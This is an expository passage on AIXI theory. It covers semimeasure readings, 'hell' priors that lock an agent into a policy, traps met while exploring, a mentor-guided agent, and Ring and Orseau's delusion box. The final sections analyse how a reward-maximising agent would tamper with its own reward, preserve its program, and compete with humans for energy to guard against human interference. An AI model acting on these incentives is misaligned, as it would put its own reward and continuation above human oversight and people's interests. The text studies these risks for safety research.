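An alternative interpretation treats a semimeasure's missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability to possible continuations. The agent evaluates a policy by its lowest expected utility over this set, which in effect assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation.

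If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives 0 forever, so each policy has the same value under both readings. The two readings diverge when the range shifts. With rewards between −1 and 0, the worst continuation gives −1 forever, so under the worst-continuation reading, ending is worth −1 in the opening example and staying is worth −0.7. The agent stays, as it did before the shift. Under this reading, adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to every normalised value, so the ranking of policies never changes.

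An environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous" shows that the readings can also disagree when all rewards are positive. Action 1 pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but half the time the environment stops before paying. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. The value of always choosing action 2 depends on what happens to the missing probability:

- If it counts as death, action 2 is worth 2/3, so action 1 is better.
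- If it goes to the worst continuation, which here pays 1 at every step, action 2 is worth 4/3 and is the better choice.
- If the agent normalises the probabilities, it ignores the peril altogether, and action 2 is worth 2.

The second reading removes the odd preference for death but builds in a pessimism that ignorance alone does not justify. Wyeth and Hutter concede this and suggest looking for a principled way to normalise instead.

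### A prior that enforces a policy

The lowest and highest possible rewards also matter when the agent is certain to survive. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter show that the threat of the lowest reward can make AIXI stick to almost any behaviour.

The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture ξ, a computable policy π and a small threshold ε. It adds a "hell" environment that produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ as long as the agent acts as π would. After the first deviation, the reward is 0 forever. The new mixture gives the hell environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. It is still universal because every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight.

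While the agent follows π, the hell environment and ξ make identical predictions, so no percept can change their relative weights. For ε = 0.01, hell always has 100 times the weight of ξ. Deviating has value 0 in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. If the value of following π under ξ is more than 0.01, the action π prescribes is the only optimal one.

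The proof uses both bounds on the reward. The lower bound of 0 means no environment can be worse than hell, and the upper bound of 1 limits how much the agent could gain by deviating. Without an upper bound, a large enough reward in some other environment could outweigh the threat of hell.

The prior can make AIXI perform very poorly. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and π gets only every third bit right. The value of π is about 1/3, well above the threshold, so AIXI follows π and does worse than an agent that guesses at random. In a bandit problem, AIXI can stay forever with any arm that has a positive expected reward.

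With a very short horizon, the threat of hell can fail to keep the agent on π. If only the next reward counts, following π is worth almost 0 whenever the agent has learned that π's next guess will be wrong. The agent then has almost nothing to lose, so it deviates and discovers that it isn't in hell. With a longer horizon, π's later correct guesses keep its value above the threshold.

With discounting, the result extends from single actions to the agent's whole performance. For any computable policy π and any margin, there is a universal mixture ξ for which AIXI's value at step 1 is within that margin of π's in every environment. The proof uses a step k after which rewards hardly affect the value. There are only finitely many histories up to step k, and π has a positive value under ξ after each of them, so one can set the threshold below the smallest of these values. AIXI then follows π until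 at least step k.

### A prior that makes every action optimal

The second construction in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* uses only the horizon. It requires a fixed lifetime m.

For an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, Leike and Hutter modify a universal machine so that every program must begin with a string of m bits. Each bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's action at that step before passing it to the rest of the program. The mixture contains every such string with equal weight. For m = 2, the four strings turn any pair of actions into 00, 01, 10 and 11, once each. The agent's choices therefore don't affect the mixture's predictions for the first m steps.

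After step m the actions matter again, but the rewards no longer count, so all policies are tied. AIXI's choice then depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

An exact tie of this kind requires that rewards stop counting after some final step. With a geometric discount of γ = 0.95 and m = 100, any two policies on the same machine would differ in value by at most about 0.006, but an exact maximiser would still act on that difference. The construction also fails if one lengthens the lifetime without changing the machine.

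### What remains of AIXI's claim to optimality

In sequence prediction, changing the universal machine changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. The two constructions show that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bias against some action can last forever.

AIXI gets the highest universal intelligence score by construction, but only if the score uses the same universal Turing machine as the agent. If the score uses a different machine, an AIXI agent with a suitable hell prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. For any given AIXI agent, one can also design a score on which it does badly, by giving almost all the weight to an environment where the agent's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever.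 The machine can also be chosen so that a policy of doing nothing scores within any given margin of the maximum.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any two policies that act differently after some history, there is an environment that produces that history and then gives the first policy a reward of 1 forever and the second a reward of 0.

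They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine. Their machines could be dismissed as contrived, and they agree that both are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require the machine and some reference machine to simulate each other with short programs, but then someone has to choose the reference machine. This requirement might also exclude fewer machines than one would hope, since for ε = 0.01 the machine with the hell prior needs only about 7 extra bits to run the original machine's programs.

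Asymptotic optimality does not depend on the machine in this way, since it requires success in every environment, however small its weight. Agents achieve it by exploring more than AIXI does, which exposes them to traps.

### Exploring into traps

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this exposure is unavoidable if the true environment satisfies the "No Heaven" assumption, under which the agent's value eventually stays at least some fixed amount below 1, the highest possible value. Individual rewards of 1 may still occur infinitely often.

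Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every computable plan of any fixed length. With probability 1, it carries out each plan infinitely often from every situation that a program can recognise and that recurs infinitely often.

The proof uses the same kind of hidden reward as Lattimore and Hutter's argument against deterministic policies. Suppose the plan is a single action and the agent stops trying it after ten tries. In another computable environment, the eleventh try would unlock a reward of 1 forever. Because the agent never makes that try, its value stays below 1 by some margin under the No Heaven assumption, which contradicts strong optimality.

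The argument extends to longer plans one step at a time. If the agent completes the first nine steps of a ten-step plan infinitely often, it is infinitely often one action away from completing the plan, so the same argument applies to the tenth. The proof works for any summable discount because the hypothetical reward is always one action away.

Suppose some plan has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The chance of surviving 1,000 separate trials is at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, and the number of trials has no limit. With probability 1, the agent therefore either is destroyed or eventually loses access to situations in which it could destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker result, which requires the dangerous situations to make up a positive share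 of all steps in the long run.

The theorem does not specify what counts as destruction. It holds for any event defined on the agent's history, so it also implies that the agent will eventually do any harmless thing that remains possible. "Incapacitated" is a strong word for some of the cases it covers, such as an agent whose owners have removed every means of self-destruction but which can still do everything else. Cohen and colleagues grant that the word doesn't suit a chess program, but argue that a person or an autopilot without access to any means of self-destruction would have lost a great deal of capacity.

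The No Heaven assumption matters less than the breadth of the optimality guarantee, because the proof needs an environment in which a dangerous action turns out to be wonderful. Cohen and colleagues say that the existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even when the assumption fails. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but an agent with a guarantee for every computable environment would have to try.

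By this standard, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks sensible. In an example with a discount factor of 0.9, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to this step never coming. At the start, trying the second action is worthwhile because its value is 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the first. But if a trial at step 100 fails, the probability that the second action will ever give a reward drops to 1/103. Another trial then has a value of at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying.

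### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Other researchers have proposed penalising risk, learning from demonstrations, exploring in simulation, or restricting the agent to actions it can probably reverse. Cohen and colleagues set a more modest goal than asymptotic optimality. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It lets a mentor choose the action when it expects to learn enough from watching. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward.

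If the effective horizon is bounded, as under geometric discounting, two results hold with probability 1. The probability that Mentee defers to the mentor goes to 0, and in the limit Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same history. The first result holds because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, as in the proof for BayesExp. The second relies on the bounded horizon because Mentee's predictions become accurate for any fixed number of steps ahead, which makes its value estimates accurate only if later rewards hardly count.

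Neither result guarantees safety. Mentee can still enter a trap while maximising reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. The mentor must also be trustworthy, but it doesn't have to be an expert. It doesn't need to recognise every danger, as long as it doesn't take the dangerous actions itself.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid containing walls, reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor or any of three exploring agents (BayesExp, Inq and a Thompson sampler). It deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The comparison favours Mentee because only Mentee had access to someone who knew the traps, but the proposal is to give the agent that access.

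### Whether a reward ceiling makes an agent content

An agent that already receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step might seem to have nothing left to gain. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau examined such agents by giving them a *delusion box*, which lets an agent rewrite its own inputs, including the reward, before they reach it.

Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to having such a box, and let r be the average reward it expects if it has the box but doesn't use it. Using the box gives a reward of 1 if the box exists, so the expected reward from using it is at least P. If the agent doesn't use the box, it can expect at most P · r + (1 − P), since rewards never exceed 1. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is 0.67 for r = 0.5 and 0.91 for r = 0.9. High ordinary rewards can delay the agent's use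 of the box, but it will use the box once it has enough evidence that the box exists.

If nothing could ever take the reward of 1 away, all further actions would be equally good, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another. Ring and Orseau then drop the assumption that the agent is safe. In their example, the environment can replace the agent's program with a simple one that sets the box to output 0. An optimal informed agent now receives 1 exactly as long as its program remains intact. It therefore behaves like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own program. (Moving the reward range below zero would not reverse this preference, because the replacement leads to a low reward and not to missing probability.)

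Ring and Orseau argue for these results but don't fully prove them, and the last one covers a special case. But a short calculation shows that the incentive is more general. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, but after each one there is a fixed chance that all later rewards will be 0. The table gives the agent's value under two geometric discounts.

| Chance of losing the reward, per step | Value for γ = 0.95 | Value for γ = 0.999 |
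|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.840 | 0.091 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.981 | 0.500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.998 | 0.909 |

Reducing the risk raises the agent's value as long as any risk remains. Because the value cannot exceed 1, the gains shrink as it approaches that limit.

How much reward the agent would give up to lower the risk depends on its horizon. Suppose it can give up one reward to cut the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. With γ = 0.95, that reward is worth 0.05 and the lower risk is worth less than 0.02, so the agent declines. With γ = 0.999, the reward is worth 0.001 and the lower risk about 0.4, so it accepts.

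The timing of a threat matters in the same way. If an agent is certain to lose all reward starting 200 steps from now, its value falls by about 0.00004 with γ = 0.95, but by 0.83 with a quadratic discount at step 1,000. As the agent with the quadratic discount ages, it has a reason to guard against increasingly distant threats.

An agent that controls its own reward usually gives up no reward by protecting that control, because it receives 1 whatever else it does. Even a tiny reduction in risk can therefore determine its choice. An article in The Decoder applies this reasoning to an advanced agent that is rewarded when a camera detects the number 1. More energy could always reduce the risk that something, such as an asteroid or human interference, damages the camera, so the agent would compete with people for all the energy it could get. This conclusion holds only if more energy keeps lowering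 the risk within the agent's horizon and the agent can win the competition.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) lists a short horizon among the proposed remedies but raises concerns about all of them. An agent that counts only the next reward has no reason to protect later ones, but it also cannot plan for them, as Hutter's chess example showed.
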